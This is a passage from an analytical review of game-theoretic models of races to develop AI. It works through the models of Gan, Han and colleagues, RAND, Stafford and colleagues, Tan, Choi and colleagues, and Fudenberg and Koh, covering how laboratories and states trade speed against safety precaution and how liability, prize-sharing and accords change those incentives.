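All these inputs are judgements about a scenario. The 18 months and the three companies come from the same AI Futures Project example as the 75 percent risk, and Gan chose most of the others. These choices affect the size of the main results more than their direction. In every case Gan reports with competing laboratories, the laboratories race faster than a common rule would allow. Whether they stop at 33 percent or go to the limit depends on inputs that nobody has measured.

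### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal safety controls and a team to check that they work, use an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

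Gan concludes that the accord does not slow the race in the model because it leaves the number of laboratories, the prize and the reward for a head start unchanged. The hurdle therefore stays at 8.3 percent a month. Audits could lead companies to do more or better safety research, but the laboratories would then race faster and lose part of the benefit. Turning the four commitments into law would make them binding but would not change these results.

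In the model, a promise by one laboratory to slow down would reduce the risk more than the accord does, but much less than a rule for all laboratories. If one laboratory adopts the common-rule speed, its two rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction that a rule for all achieves. UChicago Harris reports that in the budget model, too, a credible commitment by one firm should lead its competitors to slow down. In Gan's model, however, if the prize were smaller than in the baseline, a small slowdown by one laboratory would lead the other two to speed up slightly.

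Gan finds that openness could cut research to 0.06 percent, the same level as under a common rule. If every laboratory published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help any of them win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance the others, so a laboratory that sped up would increase the danger from all of them. In practice, laboratories would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

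The conclusion about the accord depends on audits having no effect on speed. Gan leaves out how monitoring and oversight work inside a company. If a laboratory's board committee held back a model after a bad audit, the laboratory would slow down, and its rivals would gain the same advantage as if it had promised to slow down and done so alone.

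## Games in which the only choices are safe and unsafe

Many race models give contestants only two options, safe and unsafe. As the market hall example showed, the prize at which contestants abandon precaution in these models depends partly on which options the modeller includes.

In the earlier race with diminishing returns, precaution fell gradually to zero as the prize rose to 800. If contestants can choose only full precaution or none, they switch from full to none at 400. If they can also choose half precaution, they no longer switch at 400, but go from full to half at 200 and from half to none at 600.

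With two options, only the total effect of precaution matters, so contestants in the races with diminishing, very steep and increasing returns all switch from safe to unsafe at a prize of 400. The two-option game can therefore understate or overstate the risk. With diminishing returns and a prize of 300, it has no risk, while contestants who can choose any level of precaution run a risk of 3 percent. At a prize of 500, the risk is 20 percent with two options and 8 percent with a free choice.

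### A race run in rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies one of the best-known two-option races. Two teams each need W rounds of safe work to reach a breakthrough worth B. Unsafe work is s times as fast (s here means speed, not precaution), so a team that always works unsafely needs only W/s rounds. Each round also yields a small income b, which the teams share in proportion to their speed. Safe work costs c per round.

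A team that always works unsafely has probability p of losing everything it has earned. A team that works unsafely half the time runs half that risk. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe team, which then earns nothing that round.

Each team follows a fixed rule instead of calculating its best choice. A team can always play safe, always play unsafe, or be "conditionally safe", which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. Teams in a population meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, so successful rules spread.

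Income from the rounds can be ignored when the prize is much larger. The table shows average payoffs per round, using the values of s = 1.5 and a prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds from one of the paper's main examples.

| A team's payoff | Formula | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | B/(2W) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
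| Unsafe against safe | (1 − p)sB/W | 120 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | (1 − p)sB/(2W) | 60 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when 1 is greater than (1 − p)s, which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

Selection favours safety only at a higher risk. In a large population, the rule more likely to take over is the one that earns more against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe team's two payoffs add up to B/(2W), and an unsafe team's add up to 3(1 − p)sB/(2W). Safety therefore spreads only if

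p > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5 these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, as Han and colleagues report. With a 50 percent chance of getting caught, putting back the small incomes and costs from their example lowers the second threshold only to 0.77.

Between the two thresholds, teams would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behavior spreads. Han and colleagues recommend regulation there. They warn that enforcing safety below the lower threshold, 0.33, would reduce welfare, but they measure welfare as the teams' average payoff. Counting damage to people outside the race would lower that threshold.

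A third threshold applies to teams that do calculate their best choice. Unsafe work is the better choice against a safe rival until p reaches 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. At p = 0.7, two safe teams therefore have no reason to change, but unsafe work still prevails in the population because a safe team that meets an unsafe one gets nothing.

Speed affects these thresholds because the payoffs are averages per round. An unsafe team collects the prize in fewer rounds, so the prize is worth 1.5 times as much per round. If teams cared about their total payoff instead, they would be better off if all of them were safe at any risk above zero, and safety would spread above p = 0.67 for any value of s.

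More competitors make safety harder to sustain, because a single unsafe team in the group takes the whole prize. With five teams and s = 1.5, the selection threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94.

### Working unsafely for only two rounds

Since the race has many rounds, a team could take partial precaution by working unsafely in only a few of them, but none of the three rules does this against a safe rival.

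Suppose a team works unsafely in only two rounds, while its rival is always safe. The team finishes in 99 rounds instead of 100 and takes the whole prize. Even at p = 0.9, its risk of disaster is 0.9 × 2/99, or about 1.8 percent. It earns about 99 per round, compared with 50 if it always works safely and 15 if it always works unsafely.

The rival could respond by working unsafely for a few more rounds. As in the all-pay auction, the teams could keep undercutting each other until every round was unsafe, and safety would then no longer be secure above p = 0.78. Leaving out intermediate choices hides a reason to be reckless in this game, whereas in the race with diminishing returns and a prize of 500 it made contestants look more reckless than they would be.

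### If the disaster also hits the safe team

So far the disaster has harmed only the team that causes it. Han and colleagues also consider a disaster that takes some or all of a safe rival's earnings. This leaves both thresholds unchanged when the prize far exceeds other earnings, because a safe team that has lost the race has almost no earnings to lose.

The result is different if a disaster does damage beyond lost earnings. As a worked example, let it cost an additional 100 in the units of the table, and let one unsafe team be enough to create the whole danger. With s = 1.5, the thresholds are:

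| Who suffers the additional damage | Teams are better off all safe | Selection favours safety |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | p above 0.33 | p above 0.78 |
| Unsafe teams only | p above 0.14 | p above 0.41 |
| Both teams | p above 0.14 | p above 0.54 |

The additional damage makes safety more attractive in both cases, but less so when a safe team also suffers the damage its unsafe rival causes, because being safe then protects it less.

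Sharing the loss also gives a team more reason to match an unsafe rival. If only unsafe teams suffer the damage, a team facing an unsafe rival does better by being safe once p exceeds 0.43. If both teams suffer it, working safely doesn't protect a team from the danger its rival creates, so being unsafe is better at any p below 1.

### When the prize is far away

In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives the payoffs for a version without inspections. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each, before allowing for disaster. Two safe teams are therefore better off than two unsafe teams only if p exceeds 0.5.

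Under Han and colleagues' formula, conditional safety spreads once p exceeds 0.25, because an unsafe team can exploit a conditionally safe one only in the first round. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks because their payoff formula applies the risk of disaster to a team that is always unsafe but not to a conditional team that has switched to unsafe work. If both faced the same risk, conditional safety would spread only above 0.5, the same point at which it makes teams better off.

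### When the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma

The RAND research organisation's report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the other finishes first with probability x, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both countries suffer a fixed shared loss.

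Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore pays if

(0.5 − x) × prize > shared loss.

Suppose the prize is 100 and x is 0.3, so a country gains 20 by accelerating. If the shared loss is less than 20, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If the loss is more than 20, the race is a coordination game, in which each country prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it.

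Abraham and colleagues describe this as a comparison between the risks and the first-mover advantage. But in their formula, the loss has to exceed only the part of that advantage that a country would gain by accelerating, which is always less than half of it.

Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium no matter how large the loss is, because once one country accelerates, both will suffer the loss anyway, and the other gains 20 by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways for the United States and China to verify each other's restraint.

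This need for trust comes from assuming that one accelerating country causes the whole loss, an assumption the report lists as a limitation. If each country's acceleration caused half the loss, a country would accelerate when the total loss was below 40 and keep to the baseline pace when it was above 40, whatever its rival did. Trust would then make no difference, as in the linear race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post, compares building superintelligent AI with not building it at all. A country that builds alone wins unless it loses control of its AI. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the probability of losing control exceeds 10 percent, because a country whose rival holds back then does better by holding back too. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival,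 since a rival that holds back can't win.

As in the RAND model, each country still builds if it expects the other to. According to a reply below the post, this can change if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe. Each country that builds would then add to the danger, and if the risk were high enough, neither would build even if the other did.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance each round that AGI arrives and ends the race. Both countries can agree to keep to the baseline pace, and to punish any violation by accelerating permanently. This threat deters cheating only if the race is likely to last long enough for the punishment to matter.

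In one example, the gain from accelerating is still 20 and the shared loss is 10, so a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. In each round without AGI, each country earns 3 if both keep to the baseline pace and 1 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 4. The agreement holds if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 52 percent.

### When a lagging state takes the gamble

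*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, gives states more choices. Two states progress through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the most capable version it can build. A state above the lowest level can also deploy a less capable version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the highest level, the technology is safe and certain to work.

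A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is the enmity from the 2013 model. If there is a disaster, both states get −1. A state at the lowest level has no safer version to use, so it must either gamble or wait.

A simplified calculation shows what decides its choice. Suppose the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys, the race ends with probability a, either because it wins or because it causes a disaster. The probability of a disaster is d, so it wins with probability a − d. Winning saves it e, while a disaster costs it 1 − e more than losing would. It therefore deploys if

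e × a > d.

If a is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the laggard deploys when enmity exceeds 0.4. If a is only 0.25, it deploys when enmity exceeds 0.8. Greater enmity makes deploying more attractive, but a laggard with little chance of success may still wait.

In the full model, the laggard might catch up and the leader can also act, so the threshold differs somewhat. In an example where e is 0.3 and a is 0.5, Stafford and colleagues find that the laggard can start to hold back when d reaches about 17 percent, compared with 15 percent under the simplified rule.

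Two states that are both at the middle stage have less to gain from a gamble, since each already has an even chance of winning. They can also use the safer version. If that version causes a disaster with probability 0.05 and a is still 0.5, they deploy it when enmity exceeds 0.2. In this simplified example, no state takes a risk when enmity is below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. Above 0.4, the laggard gambles, and the danger can fall if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues prove a similar pattern when the safer version's risk is low, the most capable version's risk is moderate, and knowledge grows slowly enough or quickly enough.

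In the model, making the technology safer can make disaster more likely. In the example with enmity of 0.3, when the most capable version has a 21 percent risk of disaster, neither state needs to use it in the safest equilibrium until one has mastered the technology. If research cuts the risk to 16 percent, both states always deploy the most capable version they can build. The change is abrupt partly because each state has so few versions to choose from.

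Stafford and colleagues find the same patterns when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The leader then has one less reason to deploy early, because it no longer needs to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster that harms both.

### What an average level of precaution means

Two-option games can produce intermediate averages, such as 30 percent safe. In Han and colleagues' calculations, new rules appear so rarely that the whole population almost always follows one rule. An average of 30 percent safe then means that everyone chooses safe at once about 30 percent of the time.

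How often teams are safe can depend on how strongly they imitate success, even when the payoffs stay the same. One example is a population of 100 teams that are either always safe or always unsafe, with s = 1.5, p = 0.7 and only the prize counted. With a weak imitation strength of 0.001, the population is safe 29 percent of the time. At 0.1, the strength Han and colleagues use in their main results, it is almost never safe.

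Differences between competitors can also produce an intermediate average level of precaution. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places teams in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. Giving every team four neighbours barely changes the results, but unsafe behaviour becomes much less common when a few teams have many rivals and most have few. Each team is still either always safe or always unsafe.

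Countries that randomise can also produce an average. In the RAND example with a gain of 20 from accelerating, there is an equilibrium in which each country keeps to the baseline pace with probability 20 divided by the shared loss. That probability is 67 percent when the loss is 30 and 25 percent when it is 80. It is better understood as how confident each country must be that the other will hold back before it does so itself. A larger loss lowers the confidence needed, so the lower percentage does not mean that a worse disaster makes countries less careful.

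The same average share of unsafe work can correspond to different risks. Suppose two teams compete, their disasters are independent, and a team that always works unsafely has a 60 percent risk of disaster. The table gives the chance of at least one disaster when half of all work is unsafe.

| How half the work comes to be unsafe | Risk proportional to unsafe work | Risk rises with the square of unsafe work |
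|---|---|---|
| Both teams are always safe in half of races and always unsafe in the rest | 42% | 42% |
| Half of teams are always unsafe, and teams meet at random | 51% | 51% |
| Every team works unsafely in half its rounds | 51% | 28% |

Each team takes partial precaution only in the last row, and only in that row can the diminishing returns to precaution lower the risk. Laboratory versions of the game, such as those in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), record each player's choices, so researchers can see which pattern produced an average.

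## Tan's model of deploying first under a shared loss

In the RAND game of Abraham and colleagues, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the shared loss is large enough. In the model in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), by contrast, the size of the shared loss has no effect on when contestants deploy.

Two states are developing AGI, and either can deploy it at any time. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays a sunk cost I, which it cannot recover. The probability π that the AGI is safe depends on how long the states spend on safety research before deployment:

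π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ).

Here τ is the research time and λ is how quickly research makes the technology safer. With no research a catastrophe is certain, and research has diminishing returns.

Safe AGI is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. Tan expects S to be close to zero. If the AGI is unsafe, each state suffers the shared loss D. The expected payoffs are:

- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
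- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, S is 0, π is 0.5 and D is 1,000. The leader's expected payoff is 50 − 500 − 10, or −460, and the follower's is −500. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, which would give each 0. But a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy expects to lose 40 less by deploying first.

### Two thresholds

Leading is better than following when V is above

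I / ((1 − 2S)π).

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The leader's own expected payoff is positive only when V is above

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

With the numbers above, the first threshold is 20 and the second is 1,020. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", where a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Raising D tenfold, to 10,000, leaves the first threshold at 20 and moves the second to 10,020.

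In the basic model, a worse catastrophe doesn't make states race harder. They still deploy whenever V exceeds 20, but more of those deployments now have a negative expected value.

Tan is right that the region widens as D increases, but the formula in Proposition 3 has a sign error. Tan measures the region as the first threshold minus the second and states that this difference increases with D. In the example, the difference is −1,000 and falls to −10,000 when D rises tenfold. The correct width is the second threshold minus the first, which increases by (1 − π)/((1 − S)π) for each unit of D.

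The cancellation means that states in the model ignore how bad a catastrophe would be, but not how likely it is, because the leader collects the prize only if the AGI is safe. If π fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the first threshold would rise from 20 to 100. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from an Australian think tank that makes the same argument for general readers, goes further than the model when it concludes that "the rational move is to ignore the risk".

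### How much safety research the states do

Tan leaves the timing of deployment to later research, but the first threshold implies an answer if V stays fixed while the research goes on. The following calculation is derived from Tan's formula and does not appear in the paper. Solving the threshold for τ gives

τ = −ln(1 − I/((1 − 2S)V)) / λ.

The table uses S = 0. The last column assumes that research halves the remaining risk every five years.

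| V divided by I | λτ | Risk of catastrophe at deployment | Research time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 50% | 5 years |
| 10 | 0.11 | 90% | 9 months |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99% | 26 days |

Precaution falls continuously towards zero as the prize grows, and it never depends on D. For large prizes, doubling the prize roughly halves the research time.

The states cannot wait longer because each would undercut the other, as in the all-pay auction. If V = 100, I = 10 and D = 1,000, and both plan to wait until the AGI is 99 percent safe, the leader expects 79 and the follower −10, so each wants to deploy just before the other. The undercutting continues back to the date at which the AGI is only 10 percent safe, where the expected prize just covers the sunk cost and both states expect −900. Each would have been far better off as the follower at 99 percent safety.

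So only the cost of deploying holds the states back. If deployment were free, they would do no safety research, however small the prize.

Better safety research would not reduce the risk either. The states always deploy when π reaches I/V (with S = 0), so doubling the speed of learning only halves the research time. Faster racing cancels the entire improvement in safety research, compared with about a third of it in Gan's model.

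As in the 2013 model, precaution never quite reaches zero because taking none makes a catastrophe certain. If AGI with no safety research were instead 80 percent safe, the states would deploy immediately whenever the prize exceeded 1.25 times the sunk cost. Precaution would still decline as the prize grew, but the entire decline would occur between a prize equal to the sunk cost and one 1.25 times as large.

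### If waiting changes what the rival does

The follower's payoff rests on the strong assumption that if a state waits, its rival immediately deploys technology that is exactly as safe. Waiting therefore prevents none of the damage, so the state has no reason to consider the damage when deciding whether to deploy.

Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much the result depends on this. In the nuclear case, a state that does not strike first survives, so its payoff from waiting is about 0. The threshold for striking is then (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is now the chance that the strike succeeds. With the same numbers, the threshold is 1,020, and it rises with D. The two cases differ because a state can avoid a nuclear war by waiting, even though the damage from one would be shared just as much.

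Most cases probably fall somewhere between the two. As a worked variant, let r be the probability that the rival deploys if a state waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys. With S = 0, the threshold becomes

(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) / π.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold if D = 1,000 | Threshold if D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 30 | 120 |
| 90% | 120 | 1,020 |
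| 50% | 520 | 5,020 |
| 0% | 1,020 | 10,020 |

A 10 percent chance that the rival holds back multiplies the threshold by six, or by 51 with the larger loss. The larger the loss, the more certain a state must be that its rival won't hold back before it can leave the damage out of its calculation.

A delay by the rival would also raise the threshold. If the rival would still deploy, but only after research had raised π from 0.50 to 0.51, the threshold with D = 1,000 would double to 40. If the rival waited until π reached 0.60, the threshold would be 220.

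A good argument on Tan's side, though, is that the rival faces the same incentives. Suppose both states intend to wait until deployment is worthwhile in its own right. With V = 100 and D = 1,000, that happens when the AGI is about 92 percent safe. The leader then breaks even and the follower expects to lose 82, so each state would rather deploy slightly earlier. The undercutting starts again, and each is right to expect the other to deploy.

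This argument assumes that research can eventually reach 92 percent. If it could never get past 90, neither state would ever gain by deploying alone, and both could wait indefinitely. The argument also assumes that each state can act just before the other does, which depends on how quickly it sees what its rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh examine that question.

Tan also argues that the cancellation still holds in a race with many contestants. More rivals do make the assumption more likely to hold, because only one of them has to deploy. If each rival independently has a 50 percent chance of deploying and D = 1,000, the threshold falls from 520 with one rival to about 83 with four.

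Tan accepts that the result can fail when states monitor each other. If reliable inspections show that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can return to the higher threshold and do more safety research. But inspections may also reveal that a rival is nearly finished, which might lead a state to rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with some way of sharing the prize.

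### When each side thinks itself safer

So far both states have been equally safe. Tan next supposes that each believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. With S = 0, the deployment threshold falls to

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self.

The loss D appears in the formula again, but now a larger loss makes a state deploy sooner. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI is 50 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 49 percent. With D = 1,000, the threshold is zero, so the state would deploy even if there were no prize. With D = 10,000, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to bring the threshold to zero.

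Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, who have each justified taking part in the race by pointing to less careful or less trustworthy rivals. Two rivals can each believe this about the other, though at most one of them can be right.

The belief justifies deployment only if the rival is almost certain to go ahead. Ignoring the prize and the sunk cost, a state lowers the risk by deploying only if

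r × (rival's risk) > own risk.

When a state's own risk is 50 percent and its rival's is 51 percent, r has to be above 98 percent. If the rival's risk were 75 percent, r would have to be above 67 percent. So a state that is only slightly safer than its rival has a very weak case for going first, unless it has excellent information about what the rival will do.

For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alarms everyone, would slow the race. If states conclude only that D is larger, the threshold doesn't change, and if each state thinks itself safer, the threshold falls. But states would probably also learn something about π from a real accident. If they lowered their estimate from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold in the symmetric case would double from 20 to 40, so the accident would have some effect, though a much weaker one than one would hope for.

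### Private liability

Since a loss that falls on both states cancels, Tan proposes one that falls only on the leader. A leader whose AGI proves unsafe would pay an extra amount P, which raises the deployment threshold to

(I + (1 − π)P) / ((1 − 2S)π).

Tan sets P by comparing the race with a planner who cares about both states. The planner counts the damage twice and deploys only if V exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which is 2,020 in the example. With S = 0, a private liability of 2D, or 2,000, gives the leader the same threshold. (This is the point at which deploying beats never deploying. A planner who could wait for more safety research might want to do so even above it.)

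Smaller liabilities would also make the states wait longer. With V = 100, solving the new threshold for π shows that a liability of 100, a tenth of the shared loss, would make them wait until the AGI was 55 percent safe instead of 10 percent. A liability of 1,000 would make them wait until it was 92 percent safe.

Tan wants states to post money before they deploy, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, because nobody could collect a fine after the end of the world. A state that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the money, whether or not anything went wrong.

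In the formula, the leader pays only if the AGI is unsafe, which happens half the time. Under the deposit scheme, an uncertified leader always loses the money, so a deposit of 1,000 would have the same effect as a liability of 2,000.

Tan concedes that no state could post a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe. The proposal suits severe accidents that people survive. A state that expects total dominance might also accept losing its deposit in order to win.

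### Prize-sharing

The other remedy is to raise S, for instance through a treaty that gives the loser part of the gains. Tan calculates the share that lifts the deployment threshold to the planner's level:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the example this is 49.5 percent. Anything much less generous does surprisingly little:

| Loser's share | Deployment threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 25% | 40 |
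| 40% | 100 |
| 49% | 1,000 |
| 49.5% | about 2,000 |
| 50% | no prize is large enough |

*Against racing to AGI*, a paper arguing that states should not hurry to build AGI first, raises a common objection to race models by questioning whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it could not, the loser's share, S, would be above zero. But this doubt weakens Tan's result less than doubt about the rival's plans does. A loser's share of 25 percent only doubles the threshold, while a 10 percent chance that the rival holds back multiplies it by six.

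At a share of exactly 50 percent, the leader bears the sunk cost and the follower gets the same benefit without it, so each state would prefer the other to go first. Tan regards too much delay as a useful safety margin, because the harm from delay is limited while the harm from deploying too early may not be.

### When firms can learn by waiting

Too much delay can also arise without any treaty. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that each decide whether to deploy early or late. Early deployment reveals whether a technology is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one before the later period. A firm that waits can test its technology privately and watch what happens to a rival that deployed first.

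A technology is unsafe with probability u. A safe technology earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs that firm a liability L. The test never flags a safe technology, but it catches an unsafe one only with probability β. If one firm deploys a safe technology early and the other follows later, the first firm keeps a market share k of more than half.

Unlike Tan's D, the liability falls only on a firm that has deployed an unsafe technology, so it is a private loss and does not cancel.

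Choi and colleagues compare the firms' choices with what would maximise their joint profit. They concentrate on cases where deploying early loses money on average in the first period, since otherwise the firms would have no joint reason to wait. The average loss for a firm that deploys alone is

A = uL − (1 − u).

Suppose first that the test is perfect. Waiting is then best for the firms jointly, because early deployment teaches them nothing that the test would not. But a firm that goes first gains a head start worth

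G = δ × (chance that both technologies are safe) × (k − 1/2),

where δ is the weight of the later period. The outcome depends on how the two compare:

- if G is greater than A, both firms deploy early;
- if G is between A/2 and A, both deploying early and both waiting are equilibria;
- if G is less than A/2, both wait.

The middle case exists because two firms that deploy early share the market, so each bears only half the early loss. This makes deploying early more attractive when the rival does it too, which Choi and colleagues describe as fear of missing out.

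For example, let u be 0.55, let L and δ be 1, and let the technologies be so similar that both are safe or neither is. A is then 0.10. If the market share k is 0.8, G is 0.135 and both firms deploy early. If k is 0.65, there are two equilibria, and if k is 0.6, both firms wait. If the two technologies were independent, both would be safe only 20 percent of the time instead of 45 percent, and even a k of 0.8 would give two equilibria. Firms that build on the same methods are more likely to race, because a firm with a safe product can expect its competitor's product to be safe too.

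Real tests miss things, which makes a rival's experience valuable. The next table applies formulas from Choi and colleagues to two technologies that are either both safe or both unsafe, with k = 0.75 and L and δ still at 1.

| Chance of being unsafe | Test catches 90%: firms' choice | Best for the firms jointly | Test catches 75%: firms' choice | Best for the firms jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
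| 54% | both early | early | both early | early |
| 57% | both early | wait | both early | early |
| 59% | both early or both wait | wait | both early | early |
| 61% | both wait | wait | one early | early |
| 63% | both wait | wait | both wait | early |
| 65% | both wait | wait | both wait | wait |

Competition can cause firms to deploy too early when they have the better test. With the weaker test, firms at 63 percent hold back when one of them should deploy to find out whether the technology works. Each would rather let the other take the risk. At 61 percent one firm does go first, and because the technologies are alike, both firms learn as much from its trial as they would from two.

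Choi and colleagues find the same order when the technologies are only partly alike. With L and δ at 1, as the danger rises from 50 percent, competition first tends to cause early deployment, then too much waiting, and finally makes no difference because nobody would deploy early anyway. A larger head start extends the range in which firms race, but not beyond a danger of two thirds. Above about 73 percent, competition no longer distorts the choice. (These ranges leave out races driven only by fear of missing out, which would make early deployment more common.)

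Firms may also wait too long when their technologies are unrelated. If the head start is small, a firm can gain by letting its rival deploy first, because the rival may fail and leave the firm the whole market.

Firms in the model can only deploy early or late, so it cannot show whether they would settle for a shorter test. The model also requires that the firms survive an accident. Choi and colleagues note that early deployment has no value as an experiment if the firm cannot withdraw an unsafe technology. In Tan's worst case, one failure ruins everyone, so a follower could not benefit from what it learned.

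Where accidents are survivable, liability can stop the race. In the example with a perfect test and a share of 0.8, both firms deploying early is no longer an equilibrium once L exceeds about 1.31. Choi and colleagues calculate the liability that would make a single firm choose as society would:

L = (harm to society) / (1 + C),

where C is what customers gain for each unit of profit. If an unsafe technology does harm of 10 and C is 4, the right liability is 2. Making the firm pay for all the harm would lead it to wait too long, because it also ignores the benefits to its customers. Tan's rule of twice the shared loss has no such discount, since customers do not appear in that model.

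The same liability aligns two firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm still wants the head start. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest reducing the advantage of going first, for example by supporting AI models that anyone can download and adapt, and by giving academic researchers more computing power so that the technologies become less alike. They doubt that governments can do enough, particularly when firms race because they fear missing out. They also see a case for direct rules on risky deployments, such as those in the EU's AI Act.

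## Fudenberg and Koh's model of when to stop developing

The states in Tan's model undercut each other because each can deploy just before its rival does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study contestants who can see when a rival stops and respond. Two firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed, and each decides only when to stop. A firm that stops cannot restart. It keeps earning from the technology it has built, but its rival's further progress reduces those earnings.

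The more advanced firm's technology determines the hazard, so a firm that stops alone does not make anyone safer. The hazard ends once both firms have stopped, but a disaster before then permanently wipes out both firms' profits. Precaution in this model means stopping sooner, and it ranges from none for a firm that never stops to full for one that stops at once.

### The stopping rule

Suppose a firm earns 100 a year and discounts the future at 5 percent, so stopping now is worth 2,000. Its profit grows by 12 percent for each year of development, and the hazard is 10 percent a year. Another month of development raises all its future profits by about 1 percent, which is worth 20. The same month carries a 0.8 percent chance of losing everything, an expected loss of about 17, so the firm keeps developing.

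In general, a firm whose rival has stopped continues as long as

proportional growth in its profit > hazard.

The firm's stopping point does not depend on the discount rate, because the gain and the loss are both proportions of the same future income. It does not depend on the level of profit either, so the firm would stop at the same point if profits doubled at every stage of the technology.

A bigger market can even shorten the race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms use the technology to cut production costs. In a larger market they already earn good margins, so further savings add proportionally less and the firms stop developing the technology sooner.

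### A jump that becomes a slope

The worked example in the table shows how much the result depends on the form of the hazard. It compares a constant hazard of 0.10 a year with one that starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.01 for each year of development. In both cases, the firm's profit grows at rate a as its own technology advances while its rival's stays fixed, and the discount rate is 0.05.

| Profit growth a | Constant hazard: firm stops | Rising hazard: firm stops | Chance of disaster with rising hazard |
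|---|---|---|---|
| 0.099 | at once | at once | 0% |
| 0.101 | never | after 0.1 years | 1% |
| 0.12 | never | after 2 years | 20% |
| 0.14 | never | after 4 years | 38% |

With the constant hazard, precaution drops from full to none when a rises above 0.10. As in the linear race, every further step offers the same gain and danger as the one before. A firm that never stops is certain to meet disaster eventually. If the firm earns 1 a year at the start, stopping is worth 20 and, at a = 0.101, never stopping is worth 20.4, so the firm accepts eventual disaster for an expected gain of 2 percent.

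With the rising hazard, the firm stops when the hazard has caught up with the growth in profit:

t = (a − 0.10)/0.01.

The jump has become a gradual change, much as it did when curvature was added to the one-shot races. Curvature in profits has the same effect. In the cost-cutting example, the hazard is constant, but each advance saves proportionally less than the last, so the firms stop after a finite time.

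A constant hazard is a natural assumption if disaster lies beyond an unknown threshold and safe progress so far gives no evidence about whether the next step is safe. The model excludes a falling hazard, which would act like increasing returns and bring back the jump.

### Two firms that see each other stop

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if both firms are still developing and each can immediately see when the other stops, the leading technology ends up between two bounds.

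The upper bound is the point at which a firm would stop if it expected its equally advanced rival to develop no further. Suppose both firms have reached it. If one stops, the other sees this and stops too, because continuing against a rival that has stopped is worth less than stopping. Continuing is never worth more than that, whatever the rival does. Each firm can therefore stop without fear of being left behind.

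The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The last firm still developing faces a rival at least that advanced. The model assumes that a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm develops at least as far as the lower bound.

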